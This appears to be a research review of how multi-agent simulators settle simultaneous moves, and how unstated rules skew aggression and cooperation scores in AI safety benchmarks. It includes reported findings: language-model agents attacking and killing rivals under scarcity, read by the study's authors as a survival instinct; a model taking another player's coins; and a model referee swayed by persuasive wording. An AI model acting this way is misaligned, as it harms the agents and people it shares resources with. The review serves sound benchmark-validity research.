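| Gathering, Leibo and colleagues | Two hits | Varied by the experimenters | No direct reward or penalty |
| Gathering, *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* | Two hits | 20 frames | – |
| Regrowing apples, Perolat and colleagues | One hit | 25 steps | The beam is five squares wide |
| HarvestPatch | One hit | 50 steps | The beam reaches three squares; four-step wait between shots |
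| Clean Up, Agapiou and colleagues | One hit | 50 steps | – |
| Allelopathic Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues | Two hits within 50 steps | 25 steps | The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps; the second costs it 10 points |

To find out how a program settles mutual fire without reading its code, a researcher can place two agents face to face, make both fire, and record which remain. In games where it takes two hits to remove an agent, each should already have taken one. If both disappear every time, both shots count. If one survives, repeating the test and swapping the agents' labels shows whether survival depends on chance, label or position.

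### Separating the possible causes

The effects of scarcity, removal time and the learner's settings on firing in Gathering were measured in training runs, but the effect of shot order in the first-strike example was only calculated. Its size in a real game would depend on how often agents fire at each other in the same step.

Suppose two agents face each other, one hit removes its target, and each fires with probability f at every step until somebody shoots. The chance that both fire in the step that ends the standoff is

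f² / (1 − (1 − f)²) = f / (2 − f)

When f is 10%, only about 5% of standoffs end with both agents firing, so the rule seldom matters. That share rises to a third when f is 50% and to 82% when f is 90%. The rule should therefore have little direct effect on peaceful agents and much more on agents that already fire often.

When a game lasts more than one step, agents also have a reason to strike first under either rule. If one hit is enough to remove a rival, an agent that fires a step earlier can't be shot back at. Collecting was dominant in the first-strike example partly because that game lasted only one step. In a longer game, agents might learn to shoot early even when simultaneous shots both count.

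Scarcity and removal time can also change the rule's effect. Suppose a longer removal raises the payoff for firing on a collector from 0.8 to 1.2. If both agents fire and their attacks are settled in random order, each then gets 0.6, while the other payoffs stay the same. The table uses Leibo and colleagues' names for the resulting games.

| Payoff from firing on a collector | Settled together | Random order |
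|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Neither greed nor fear: both collect | Stag Hunt: both collect or both fire |
| 1.2 | Chicken: each fires half the time, or one fires and the other collects | Prisoner's Dilemma: both fire |

In this illustration, longer removal encourages firing under either rule, and random order adds fear in both rows. An experiment that varied only removal time could show that longer removal increases aggression, but not that the size of the increase depends on the rule.

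The length of training can also reverse the result. In the game with regrowing apples, agents were learning not to shoot before episode 900, but after 3,000 episodes shooting was the better strategy. The rewards matter too. In SocialJax's Commons Harvest: Closed, Guo and colleagues raised the average return from 71 to 338 by making agents share all their rewards instead of keeping their own. They measured how many apples remained, not how often agents fired, so the improvement does not necessarily mean fewer attacks.

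The rule for settling simultaneous shots can change measured aggression even when the agents' policies are fixed. Perolat and colleagues measure peace by the average number of agents in play. When two agents shoot each other once, they lose 50 steps of play between them if both shots count and 25 if only one does, so the same exchange would look twice as damaging when both count. The number of recorded shots could also differ. If the program settles shots in random order and discards the loser's shot before recording it, the log contains one shot instead of two.

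Neither Leibo and colleagues nor Perolat and colleagues changed the order of shots while keeping everything else the same. Leibo and colleagues varied environmental settings separately from some of the learner's settings, and Perolat and colleagues isolated the effect of access to an attack by running agents without the beam. A researcher could train agents under both rules at several levels of apple supply and removal time, keeping the learner and length of training the same. The researcher should also test each trained policy under the other rule without further learning. Any change in that test would be the rule's direct effect, and any further change after retraining would come from what the agents learned.

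## Conflicts between language-model agents

The agents in Gathering learned from rewards, so a rule could change their behaviour by changing which actions were rewarded. A language model used as an agent usually does not change during the run. At each step, the simulator sends the model a prompt that describes the situation, and the model replies with an action.

A conflict resolution rule can affect what a language-model agent tries to do only if the prompt describes the rule or the agent sees how earlier conflicts turned out. Otherwise, changing the rule affects only which agent gets the contested item.

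### Replies in turn or together

The simplest program applies each reply as it arrives, so the fastest model gets a contested item, which creates the same kind of race as on a stock exchange.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared five rules in a simulator built for language-model agents. They used scripted agents that always take a shortest path, so that only the rule varied. In one test, six agents had to pass through a doorway within 24 steps. In another, four agents had to visit the same central cell and return home.

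| Rule | Reached their goals through the doorway | Failed to move eight or more times in a row at the doorway | Visited the centre and returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual blocking | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| One reply after another | 90% | 4% | 100% |
| Fixed priority | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| Random arbitration | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| Rotating priority | 89% | 8% | 100% |

Whether the rule let one of the competing agents move mattered far more than which agent it chose. But the scripted agents never step aside for one another, and mutual blocking, where neither agent moves, performs worst under that condition. A language-model agent might wait if it noticed the jam.

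Chen, Ye and colleagues also applied all five rules to the steps they could reconstruct from 30 earlier runs with language-model agents. The rules gave identical positions every time because no two agents had tried to enter the same cell in 5,379 decisions. The agents had moved only 150 times. A later live test produced one contested step before a server error ended it. As of October 2026, the researchers still said that a balanced comparison of the rules with language models was missing.

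The order in which agents act can matter even when they are not competing. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three different models answered questions one after another. Changing only their order moved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, between 48% and 78%. Accuracy often fell when the smallest model answered last. Turn order determined what information each model had and which one gave the final answer, so the result does not concern aggression.

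### Rationing a shared resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim to test whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately requests an amount, and the program fills all the requests at once. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses and the fishing ends.

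When the agents request more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents. An agent stops receiving fish once it has what it asked for. Piatti and colleagues chose this method so that no agent would benefit from its place in the order.

An agent also gains little under this method by asking for too much. Suppose four agents request 20 tons each and the fifth requests 100. If each agent still waiting is equally likely to get the next ton, the fifth agent gets about 23 tons on average. It would get 56 tons if the program cut every request by the same proportion, and an average of 60 if it filled whole requests in random order.

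The agents can't respond to this difference. Their prompts don't explain what happens in a shortage, and they can't learn it from experience, because a shortage empties the lake and ends the fishing.

The rule can still affect equality scores. Piatti and colleagues measure equality on a scale where 100% means all agents collected the same amount. If all five agents requested the whole lake, handing out the fish one ton at a time would give a score of about 90%, while filling whole requests in random order would give one agent everything and a score of 20%. Llama-3-70B never made a resource last beyond the first month, yet its equality score was 90.7%. Its agents may have made similar, moderate requests, but five agents that each tried to take everything would have scored about the same under the one-ton rule.

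GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, later tested other models, Japanese instructions and a version in which agents remove trash instead of catching fish. In groups that mixed models, they found that strong ones could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. An agent's restraint may therefore depend on its partners as well as its own model. None of these tests changed how the program rations a shortage.

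### A model as referee

Code can settle only the conflicts its programmer planned for, so if agents may attempt anything they can describe, a designer can have another language model decide what happens. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, does this with a "game master", a role borrowed from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), agents submit attempted actions, and the game master decides and writes down what happens. This is Ferber and Müller's division between influences and reaction, with a language model computing the reaction.

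*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced the original version, in which the game master's update function took the action of one named player at a time. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that lets agents act simultaneously (as traders might when submitting orders), in sequence (as in a conversation), or whenever they like (as on social media). In sequential play, the designer can fix the order or let the game master choose it and thereby decide who gets the first chance at anything scarce.

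Simultaneous play removes the first move but not the need for a decision. Suppose Alice and Bob both reach for the last loaf of bread. Alice writes, "I take the loaf." Bob writes, "Since I'm standing right beside the shelf, I easily take the loaf." Code that recognises only the action "take loaf" would treat the two alike, but a language model might not. The rule's probabilities then depend on the text as well as the actions:

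ρ(o | s, a, w)

Here w is the wording of the attempts and their order in the game master's prompt. If Bob gets the loaf more often because of how his attempt is phrased, the simulator has a priority rule that no one deliberately wrote.

The purpose of a simulation can have a similar effect. Vezhnevets and colleagues explain that a designer who wants a good story may put that ahead of consistent procedure, and may cast agents as protagonist and antagonist. Such a game master might give the loaf to whichever agent makes the story better. A designer who wants to compare models needs a fair and repeatable procedure.

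Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, measured how much wording can sway a model acting as referee. For each action in a horror role-playing game, 22 models had to decide whether the player needed to roll dice or succeeded automatically. GPT-5.4 wrongly waived a required roll 8% of the time when the player described the action plainly, and 43% of the time when the player added an irrelevant justification, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. Other models were much steadier. Claude Sonnet 5 made the wrong decision in 3% of all cases.

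If a roll succeeds half the time, GPT-5.4's errors would raise a player's overall chance of success from 54% to 72%. But each test involved only one player, so the claim that a persuasive agent would beat a plain-spoken rival is still an inference. A researcher could test it by giving a referee the same conflict many times while swapping the agents' names, order and wording.

Designers can also limit what the referee decides. Concordia lets them combine code with calls to a language model, so the model could interpret each attempt while code picks the winner at random. In the simulator that Chen, Ye and colleagues tested, agents can choose only from a fixed list of actions.

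Even when agents choose from a fixed list of actions, a model that reports the results still influences them. In the military simulation of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), six nation agents choose from 30 actions, and a "world model" summarises each turn for them. If two nations' actions clashed, each nation would respond to the clash as the summary described it.

### Attacks under scarcity

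Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether language-model agents attack one another when resources run out. Their world resembles Sugarscape, a simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. Agents use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and they die when they run out. The prompt sets no goal but lists the available actions, which include sharing energy and killing nearby agents to take their energy.

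In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with their usual prompt, then again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

| Model | Attacks, usual prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, usual prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
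| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences between models are large, but each condition probably had only six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect. The paper's text also contradicts its table for Gemini 2.5 Flash, describing attacks under the "game" prompt and none under the usual one.

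Masumori and Ikegami's results do not clearly support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. They also interpret GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a survival instinct, because the attacks became rarer when a sentence added to the prompt called the situation a game. The same drop could also have occurred if the model was continuing a familiar kind of survival story and the added sentence suggested a different one.

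The paper does not state the order in which the agents acted or what happened if both attacked at once. As when agents shoot each other simultaneously in the grid games, the rule for resolving attacks could determine whether one agent or both died without changing the share of trials with an attack.

One agent justified its attack by writing that the other agent had "already attacked me", although the prompt describes attacks as lethal. Either attacks did not always kill their target at once, or the model was mistaken. This uncertainty makes the rule for settling simultaneous moves harder to guess. If targets could survive and strike back, the rule would also affect how many attacks followed the first.

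In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked even without extreme scarcity, while GPT-4.1-mini agents did not attack. The model clearly matters here, but all the agents were under the same unstated rule for settling simultaneous moves, so the comparison cannot show how much the rule contributed.

### Coins, monsters and coloured blocks

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on ten games in *VS-BENCH*. One is a version of the Coin Game on a five-by-five grid with a red coin and a blue coin. The rules given for this version do not cover two players reaching the same coin at the same time. The original Coin Game program always decided that case in Red's favour.

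On a scale where 0 matches random play and 100 matches an ideal player, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.4 in the Coin Game. Its play was far from random, since it collected many coins, including the other player's. But two players that take every coin gain nothing on average, so this strategy can score the same as random play. InternVL3-78B collected fewer coins but cooperated more, and it scored 5.0. Human players averaged 38.1.

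Deferring to another player requires some idea of what that player will do. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues asked models to predict the other player's next move. In the Coin Game, o3 was right 59% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses, so its habit of taking the other player's coins doesn't seem to come simply from an inability to predict.

o3's score depended heavily on its instructions. Its raw score averaged 11.2 when Xu and colleagues told it to collect only coins of its own colour, and −0.1 when they told it to collect every coin. The table labels these figures as results for Hanabi, a card game, but they are probably from the Coin Game, because Hanabi has no negative scores and the text describes the Coin Game first.

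Two other games reward players for meeting. In Monster Hunt, each player can eat apples alone for 2 points or join the other to defeat a monster for 5 points each. A player that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. In Battle of the Colors, both players must stand on blocks of the same colour to score, and each earns more on its own colour. If joint success required both agents to stand in the same cell, a rule against sharing cells would make it impossible, and the agents would look uncooperative regardless of their tendency to cooperate.

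### Forks, files and locks

Some conflicts last more than one step because an agent can keep a resource it has taken. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies this with the Dining Philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork and keeps it, nobody can ever eat.

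The table shows how often groups got stuck in runs of up to 30 steps.

| Agent | Acting simultaneously | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

Acting in turn helped most models because each philosopher could see what the previous one had done. In its failed turn-based runs, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck because it chose to wait in about 36% of its actions and philosophers held single forks without releasing them.

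When two philosophers reach for the same fork simultaneously, the program gives it to the lower-numbered one. This rule has no effect when everyone takes the left fork, since each reaches for a different one. It matters under one of the prompts that Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried as a remedy, which told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Within each of two pairs of neighbours, both philosophers then reach for the same fork in the first step, and the lower-numbered one gets it. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash never got stuck, but some philosophers had an advantage over their neighbours.

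Other changes of wording had similar effects. When the prompt asked Gemini to consider what the others would do, groups got stuck in 5% of runs. Groups that exchanged three rounds of messages before each action never got stuck, but those that exchanged only one round still got stuck in 87% of runs. These results show that prompts and timing can strongly affect coordination, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not vary the rule that decides who wins a contested fork.

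Coding agents that share files can run into the same problem. While one agent holds a *lock* on a file, no other agent may edit it. If one agent locks file A and needs B while another locks B and needs A, both are stuck. Making every agent lock files in alphabetical order prevents this.

Locks also encourage hoarding. An agent that will need a file again in five minutes has a reason to keep it locked, because if it releases the file, it may have to wait for another agent to finish. Meanwhile, the other agents that need the file have to wait. A *lease*, which is a lock that expires, limits this wait but gives agents a reason to rush or to renew early.

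*Merging* lets each agent edit its own copy, and a program then combines the changes. If the rule is that the second agent to submit changes to the same lines must redo its work, agents benefit from submitting small changes early and avoiding files that others are editing, even when those files need the most work.

These predictions are based on incentives, and an agent would behave as predicted only if it had trained under such a rule or reasoned about it. DPBench supports the narrower point that language models can hold shared items too long or wait too much without training on the task.

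### Model, wording or rule

An attack recorded in these studies may result from the model's habits, the wording of the prompt or the conflict resolution rule. The studies varied these factors to different degrees.

| Study | Models | Wording | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Eight | With and without the "game" sentence | Unstated |
| Xu and colleagues | Fifteen | Selfish or cooperative instructions | Unstated for a contested coin |
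| Piatti and colleagues | Fifteen | With and without a reminder of what happens if everyone takes too much | Random rationing throughout |
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Five | Five prompts | Simultaneous or in turn; the lower number always wins a contested fork |
| Chen, Ye and colleagues | Scripted agents in the main tests | – | Five rules |

None of these studies separated the effects of the model, the wording and the rule for settling simultaneous moves on attacks. There is direct evidence that the model and the wording matter, but the rule's effect on language models' attacks has not yet been measured.

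A researcher could measure the effect of the rule on aggression by running the same model under two rules for mutual attacks, with and without an explanation of the rule in the prompt. If the model attacks more often under one rule only when the prompt explains it, the model is responding to the description. If the difference appears without an explanation, and only after the agents have seen some attacks, they are responding to experience. If the number of deaths differs but the number of attempted attacks does not, the rule is affecting outcomes rather than behaviour.

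Such a test would need many more trials than Masumori and Ikegami seem to have run. A researcher would need about 58 trials under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attacks from 50% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level.

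## What the rules mean for safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system would behave dangerously. Some of these tests place agents in a simulator and count how often they attack, grab or yield. If an agent attacks often, researchers may infer that it is aggressive and would also be aggressive elsewhere. Agapiou and colleagues propose using Melting Pot in this way, to check whether trained agents reduce the rewards of the unfamiliar agents they join, as a possible sign of how they would affect people.

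The inference depends on two kinds of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines *construct validity* as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Here, the attack count must reflect a trait of the agent, not a feature of the simulator. A result has *external validity* if it also holds outside the test, for example where a company later uses the agent.

An agent can score well on a benchmark without having the trait the benchmark is meant to measure. In one of Melting Pot's cooking scenarios, agents that acted at random did better than every trained agent because they stayed out of the way of competent partners, even though they had not learned to be considerate.

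*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, for two signs of construct validity: scores should agree with other tests of the same trait, and they should not follow tests of different traits. For aggression, this means an agent that attacks more than others under one conflict resolution rule should also do so under another, and its attack rate should not depend on its place in the program's list.

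Such evidence is often missing. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How an unstated rule can mislead

At the contested cell, an agent that maximises its own payoff goes 40%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the rule. The comparison is with an agent that maximises both players' total payoff. Each agent plays against a copy of itself, and the two copies must go equally often.

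| Rule | Agent that maximises its own payoff | Agent that maximises the total |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual blocking with a penalty of 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Mutual blocking | 80% | 40% |
| Random winner | 100% | 80% |

The agent that cares about both players would score 80% on a benchmark that picks winners at random, and the selfish agent would score the same on one with mutual blocking. If neither benchmark's paper stated its rule, a reader would conclude that the two agents were equally aggressive.

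The selfish agent contests more often in every row, so here the rule changes the rates but not the ranking. Rankings can flip when one agent adapts to the rule and another does not. Suppose a language-model agent's prompt never mentions the rule, and the agent goes 60% of the time under all three rules. The selfish learner would look less aggressive than the language model under mutual blocking with a penalty, and more aggressive under the other two rules.

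The rule can also distort measures of cooperation. Guo and colleagues judge cooperation in one SocialJax game, Coop Mining, by how much gold the agents mine. Two to four agents must mine the gold within three steps of each other, and each of them then gets 8 points. If more than four try, the ore resets and nobody gets anything. Four agents that all try to cooperate could therefore score well, but adding a fifth that also tries to cooperate could cut the score to zero.

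SocialJax measures cooperation in Clean Up by counting cleaned river tiles. In the older program where Terry and colleagues found the beam fault, the same actions would clean one tile or two, depending on the agents' labels, so the same behaviour could score as twice as cooperative. There is no evidence that SocialJax has this fault.

### What reproducibility studies have found

Chance in training can also make agents look different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' results differed significantly. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number of runs a comparison needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 2021 warning about a common set of Atari video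 games. When there was no real improvement, comparing average scores from five runs per game would still suggest one more than half the time.

Melting Pot's ranking of algorithms changed between its two releases. In the first release, V-MPO ranked highest of three algorithms and the simplest ranked lowest. In the second, the simplest ranked highest. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because the simplest algorithm had gained a component for normalising rewards, which V-MPO already had. They had also added new scenarios and changed the computing set-up. Both rankings were based on reward, but a ranking by aggression could be just as sensitive to such details.

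More recent studies show that these problems persist. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five implementations of the learning algorithm PPO on 56 Atari games. Even the high-performing implementations differed significantly on nine games after the researchers fixed one inconsistency between them. In Atlantis, one implementation averaged about 2.1 million points and two others about 0.9 million. These were single-agent games, so the differences did not come from conflicts between agents.

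*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested how much the number of training runs matters. With three runs per method, the ranking of the methods was still unclear. The average width of the uncertainty interval fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. Using few runs could also make results look less variable than they were.

Multi-agent studies often have few training runs. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per game. *TANDEM* (2026) compares methods after training each one once and testing it on 100 new episodes, and acknowledges that its conclusions depend on that single training run. Testing on 100 episodes measures one trained policy precisely but does not show what a second training run would produce.

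Reporting a seed may not make a run repeatable either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) discloses that its program used the seeds to label runs but never passed them to the simulator or the learning code. The three runs per configuration were still independent, but nobody could recreate one from its seed. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), by contrast, reports that independent machines reproduce a test run to within about two parts in ten million. That rules out accidental differences between machines, but a program that always favours agent 1 can be equally repeatable.

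Separate learners also make results vary between runs because they can take different roles. Under mutual blocking, agent 1 may go every time in one run and never in the next. Its contesting rate then has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points across runs, even though the two agents average 50% in every run. A paper that reports only agent 1 from three runs could therefore show anything from complete deference to constant contesting.

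### What benchmarks disclose about simultaneous actions

Among recent benchmarks, *Coordination Matters* (2026) discloses its rule for settling conflicts most clearly. It introduces STAT, a test of how well cooperating agents divide up tasks. If several agents select the same task, the nearest gets it and the others stay idle for that step. If agents are equally near, the tie is broken by agent number. The program records every such conflict, so researchers can distinguish teams that earn similar rewards but waste different amounts of effort. The tie-break still favors some agent numbers over others, but readers can see this and test for it.

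Melting Pot's first paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), describes games in which agents collect tokens and compare them when one shoots another. The agent with the lower payoff usually leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the agent that was hit leaves.

This rule gives even cooperators a reason to shoot first if they expect to interact anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, two agents that hold only "cooperate" tokens get 3 points each when they interact. Since that is a tie, the shooter stays in play and the target loses 200 steps. Someone counting shots might call this aggression, although both agents chose to cooperate in the underlying game. The rule's description doesn't specify which agent counts as the shooter if both fire in the same step.

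| Benchmark | What its description states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STAT | The nearest agent gets a contested task; ties go by agent number | – |
| Melting Pot, 2021 token games | The target leaves after a tied interaction | Who counts as the shooter if both fire |
| Melting Pot 2.0, rules common to all games | What agents see and how they move | How the program settles simultaneous actions |
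| SocialJax | Rewards, regrowth rates and the limit on miners | Who enters a contested cell; mutual fire |
| DPBench | The lower-numbered philosopher gets a contested fork | – |
| VS-Bench, Coin Game | The reward for each coin | Who gets a coin that both players reach |

A program's rule may be fair even if the paper doesn't describe it. Where the code is public, a researcher can find the rule there or test for it. But readers of the paper cannot tell how much of a reported attack rate is due to the rule. When they introduced Lab2D, Beattie and colleagues complained more broadly that in calls for rigour in AI research "the humble simulation environment gets short-changed."

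### When one rule is enough

A benchmark designer could reply that the rule is part of the task. Chess results depend on the rules of chess and are still valid. If every agent trains and plays under the same stated rule, differences between agents show how they behave in that game. The comparison of selfish and team-minded agents supports this reply, since the selfish agent contested more often under all three rules.

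This defence covers a claim such as "A attacks more than B in this game", but not "A attacks 30% of the time because it is aggressive" or a prediction about a game with another rule. The paper must also state the rule, because otherwise another researcher may rebuild the game differently.

Some rule changes have no effect. *Verse* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying multi-agent scenarios, proves that the order of actions cannot matter when no agent's action changes anything that another agent's decision depends on. Either order then leads to the same state as a simultaneous move. The condition fails when two cars each see the other and both decide to change lanes. It can hold in a large grid world where agents are too far apart to affect one another.

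Conflicts may also be too rare to matter, as in the language-model runs that Chen, Ye and colleagues re-examined. A designer can count conflicts in a log to see how often the rule directly changed an outcome.

With trained agents, however, the rule itself can cause a low conflict count. If one agent always takes the item and the other yields only because the rule makes contesting pointless, the log will contain no conflicts. A low count is therefore stronger evidence about agents that never learned under the rule than about agents that did.

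### Swapping labels

The cheapest test keeps the rule and swaps the agents' labels. A researcher can do it in three steps.

1. Run the single-step test for hidden priority on states in which two agents are in conflict, many times under both labellings.
2. Run whole episodes with trained policies A and B, first with A as agent 1 and then with A as agent 2. Keep each policy's starting position the same.
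3. Compare A's attack rate and reward in the two sets of episodes.

If A attacks 30% of the time as agent 1 and 20% as agent 2, its label changes its attack rate by 10 percentage points. The average of 25% describes A better than either number, but the paper should also report the gap. If each policy's input includes its label, the first step helps separate a bias in the program from behavior the policies learned.

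Tests of language models need an additional swap because the models may respond to names and numbers in the prompt. *SCARCE* (2026) describes coding agents that bid for places in a queue. When three bids tied at 250, an agent running the model GLM-5.3 ranked them by their original queue numbers, which it called "the least arbitrary tiebreak". In another exchange, an agent offered to ignore queue rank and favour a rival that had explained its situation more explicitly. Researchers should swap the names in the prompt separately from the order in the program. If only swapping the names changes behaviour, the model is responding to the names.

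### Swapping the rule

Researchers need to make the rule change twice, once for the final test alone and once before training. The case of two agents that share a policy and contest a cell illustrates this.

| Rule in training | Rule in the test | How often each agent goes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual blocking | Mutual blocking | 80% | 0.20 |
| Mutual blocking | Random winner | 80% | 0.52 |
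| Random winner | Random winner | 100% | 0.50 |
| Random winner | Mutual blocking | 100% | 0 |

Changing the rule only in the test raises the payoff from 0.20 to 0.52 but leaves the contesting rate at 80%. Retraining the agents under the new rule raises the rate to 100%, so a researcher who changed only the test would wrongly conclude that the rule does not affect how often agents contest. In longer games, changing the rule in the test may alter the rate even without retraining, because the agents reach different states.

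The last row shows that agents trained with a random winner collide every time when tested under mutual blocking, so neither ever gets the item. A benchmark that used a random winner in both training and testing would not detect this failure.

An experiment in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) comes close to retraining agents under each rule. Two agents on a four-by-four grid share one key, and each has a door to unlock. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. For that to happen, the agent that gets the key first must drop it after using it. The other agent never learns whether its partner left the key on purpose.

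Malenfant and Richards trained agents with three orders of play: the same agent always moved first, the agents alternated from episode to episode, or the program picked the first mover at random for each episode. Compared with the fixed order, alternating greatly reduced how often both doors opened, and random choice almost eliminated success. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the agents could no longer predict who would reach the key when both were equally close to it.

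With the same learning method, the orders that treated the agents more equally produced less cooperation. A benchmark with the fixed order would have made these learners look much more cooperative than one with a random order. But the experiment measured shared success in a cooperative task, and the agents could not attack. It also did not test the trained policies under orders other than the one each was trained with, so it cannot separate the order's immediate effect from its effect on learning.

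### Counting behaviours separately

A single aggression score can hide a switch from one behaviour to another. If a new rule makes shooting less useful, an agent may stop firing and block a doorway instead. Its attack rate would fall even if its rival got no more apples than before. Measuring shooting and blocking separately would reveal the switch.

| Rate | What to count | What to divide it by |
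|---|---|---|
| Contesting | Attempts to take something another agent could also take | Steps in which the agent could have made such an attempt |
| Blocking | Steps spent in a cell another agent needs, without collecting anything | Steps in which the agent could have occupied such a cell |
| Attacking | Attacks with another agent in range | Steps with another agent in range |
| Yielding | Items left alone when a rival was likely to take them | Chances to take such items |

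The log should record attempts as well as outcomes, since a rule may cancel an attack before it takes effect. Measuring blocking and yielding also requires comparing these runs with runs in which the agent is alone. Lab2D programs can already record an event whenever a chosen condition occurs, such as two agents trying to enter one cell.

SocialJax's version of the Coin Game shows why a safety benchmark needs more than one measure. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by how many coins of their own colour the agents collect. Agents trained on their own rewards collected about 101, or 61% as many as agents trained on a shared reward, but their average return was 39, only 24% of the shared-reward agents' 164. They also took each other's coins, which the cooperation measure does not count.

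*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that validity is harder to check without details about individual test items. For a simulator, the equivalent would be a public record of each conflict, with the agents' attempts, the winner and the rule that settled it. Other researchers could then calculate their own rates without repeating the training.

### How many training runs a test needs

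Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new rule raises the attack rate from 20% to 30%. Each training run produces one attack rate, averaged over the agents and over many test episodes. In a pilot study, these rates have a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points across runs. The difference to detect, Δ, is also 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs under each rule is about

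n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² = 15.7 × 10² / 10² ≈ 16

A correction for small samples raises this to 17 runs under each rule, or 34 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 64 runs under each rule, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points instead of 10, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 16 runs under each rule, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 99.

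Counting steps instead of runs would be a mistake, because all the steps in a run come from the same trained policies. Suppose the researcher trains agents three times under each rule and records 10,000 steps per run. Treating all 30,000 steps under each rule as independent gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between rules, so a gap of 2 points looks conclusive. With the run as the unit, the standard error is about 8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. With three runs per rule, the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points or more.

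Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. The two runs in each pair start with the same random seed but use different rules, and the researcher analyses the difference between their attack rates. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much these differences vary. In the example, if the attack rates within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, about 10 pairs are enough, which means 20 runs instead of 34. Pairing does not reduce the number of runs if the attack rates are uncorrelated.

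That correlation may be weak when a small early difference can determine which agent becomes the taker. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies the general problem in a multi-agent economic simulation. The conflict resolution rule can also disturb the pairing if a coin toss uses up a number from the random sequence that controls apple growth, because every later apple may then appear in a different place. Giving the rule its own random sequence avoids this.

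Faster simulators make such tests practical. Guo and colleagues can train agents on their Coin Game for a billion steps in about three hours, so 34 runs would take a little over four days on one machine. They report 150 hours for one older set-up, at which rate the same test would take about seven months.

### Choosing a rule for training

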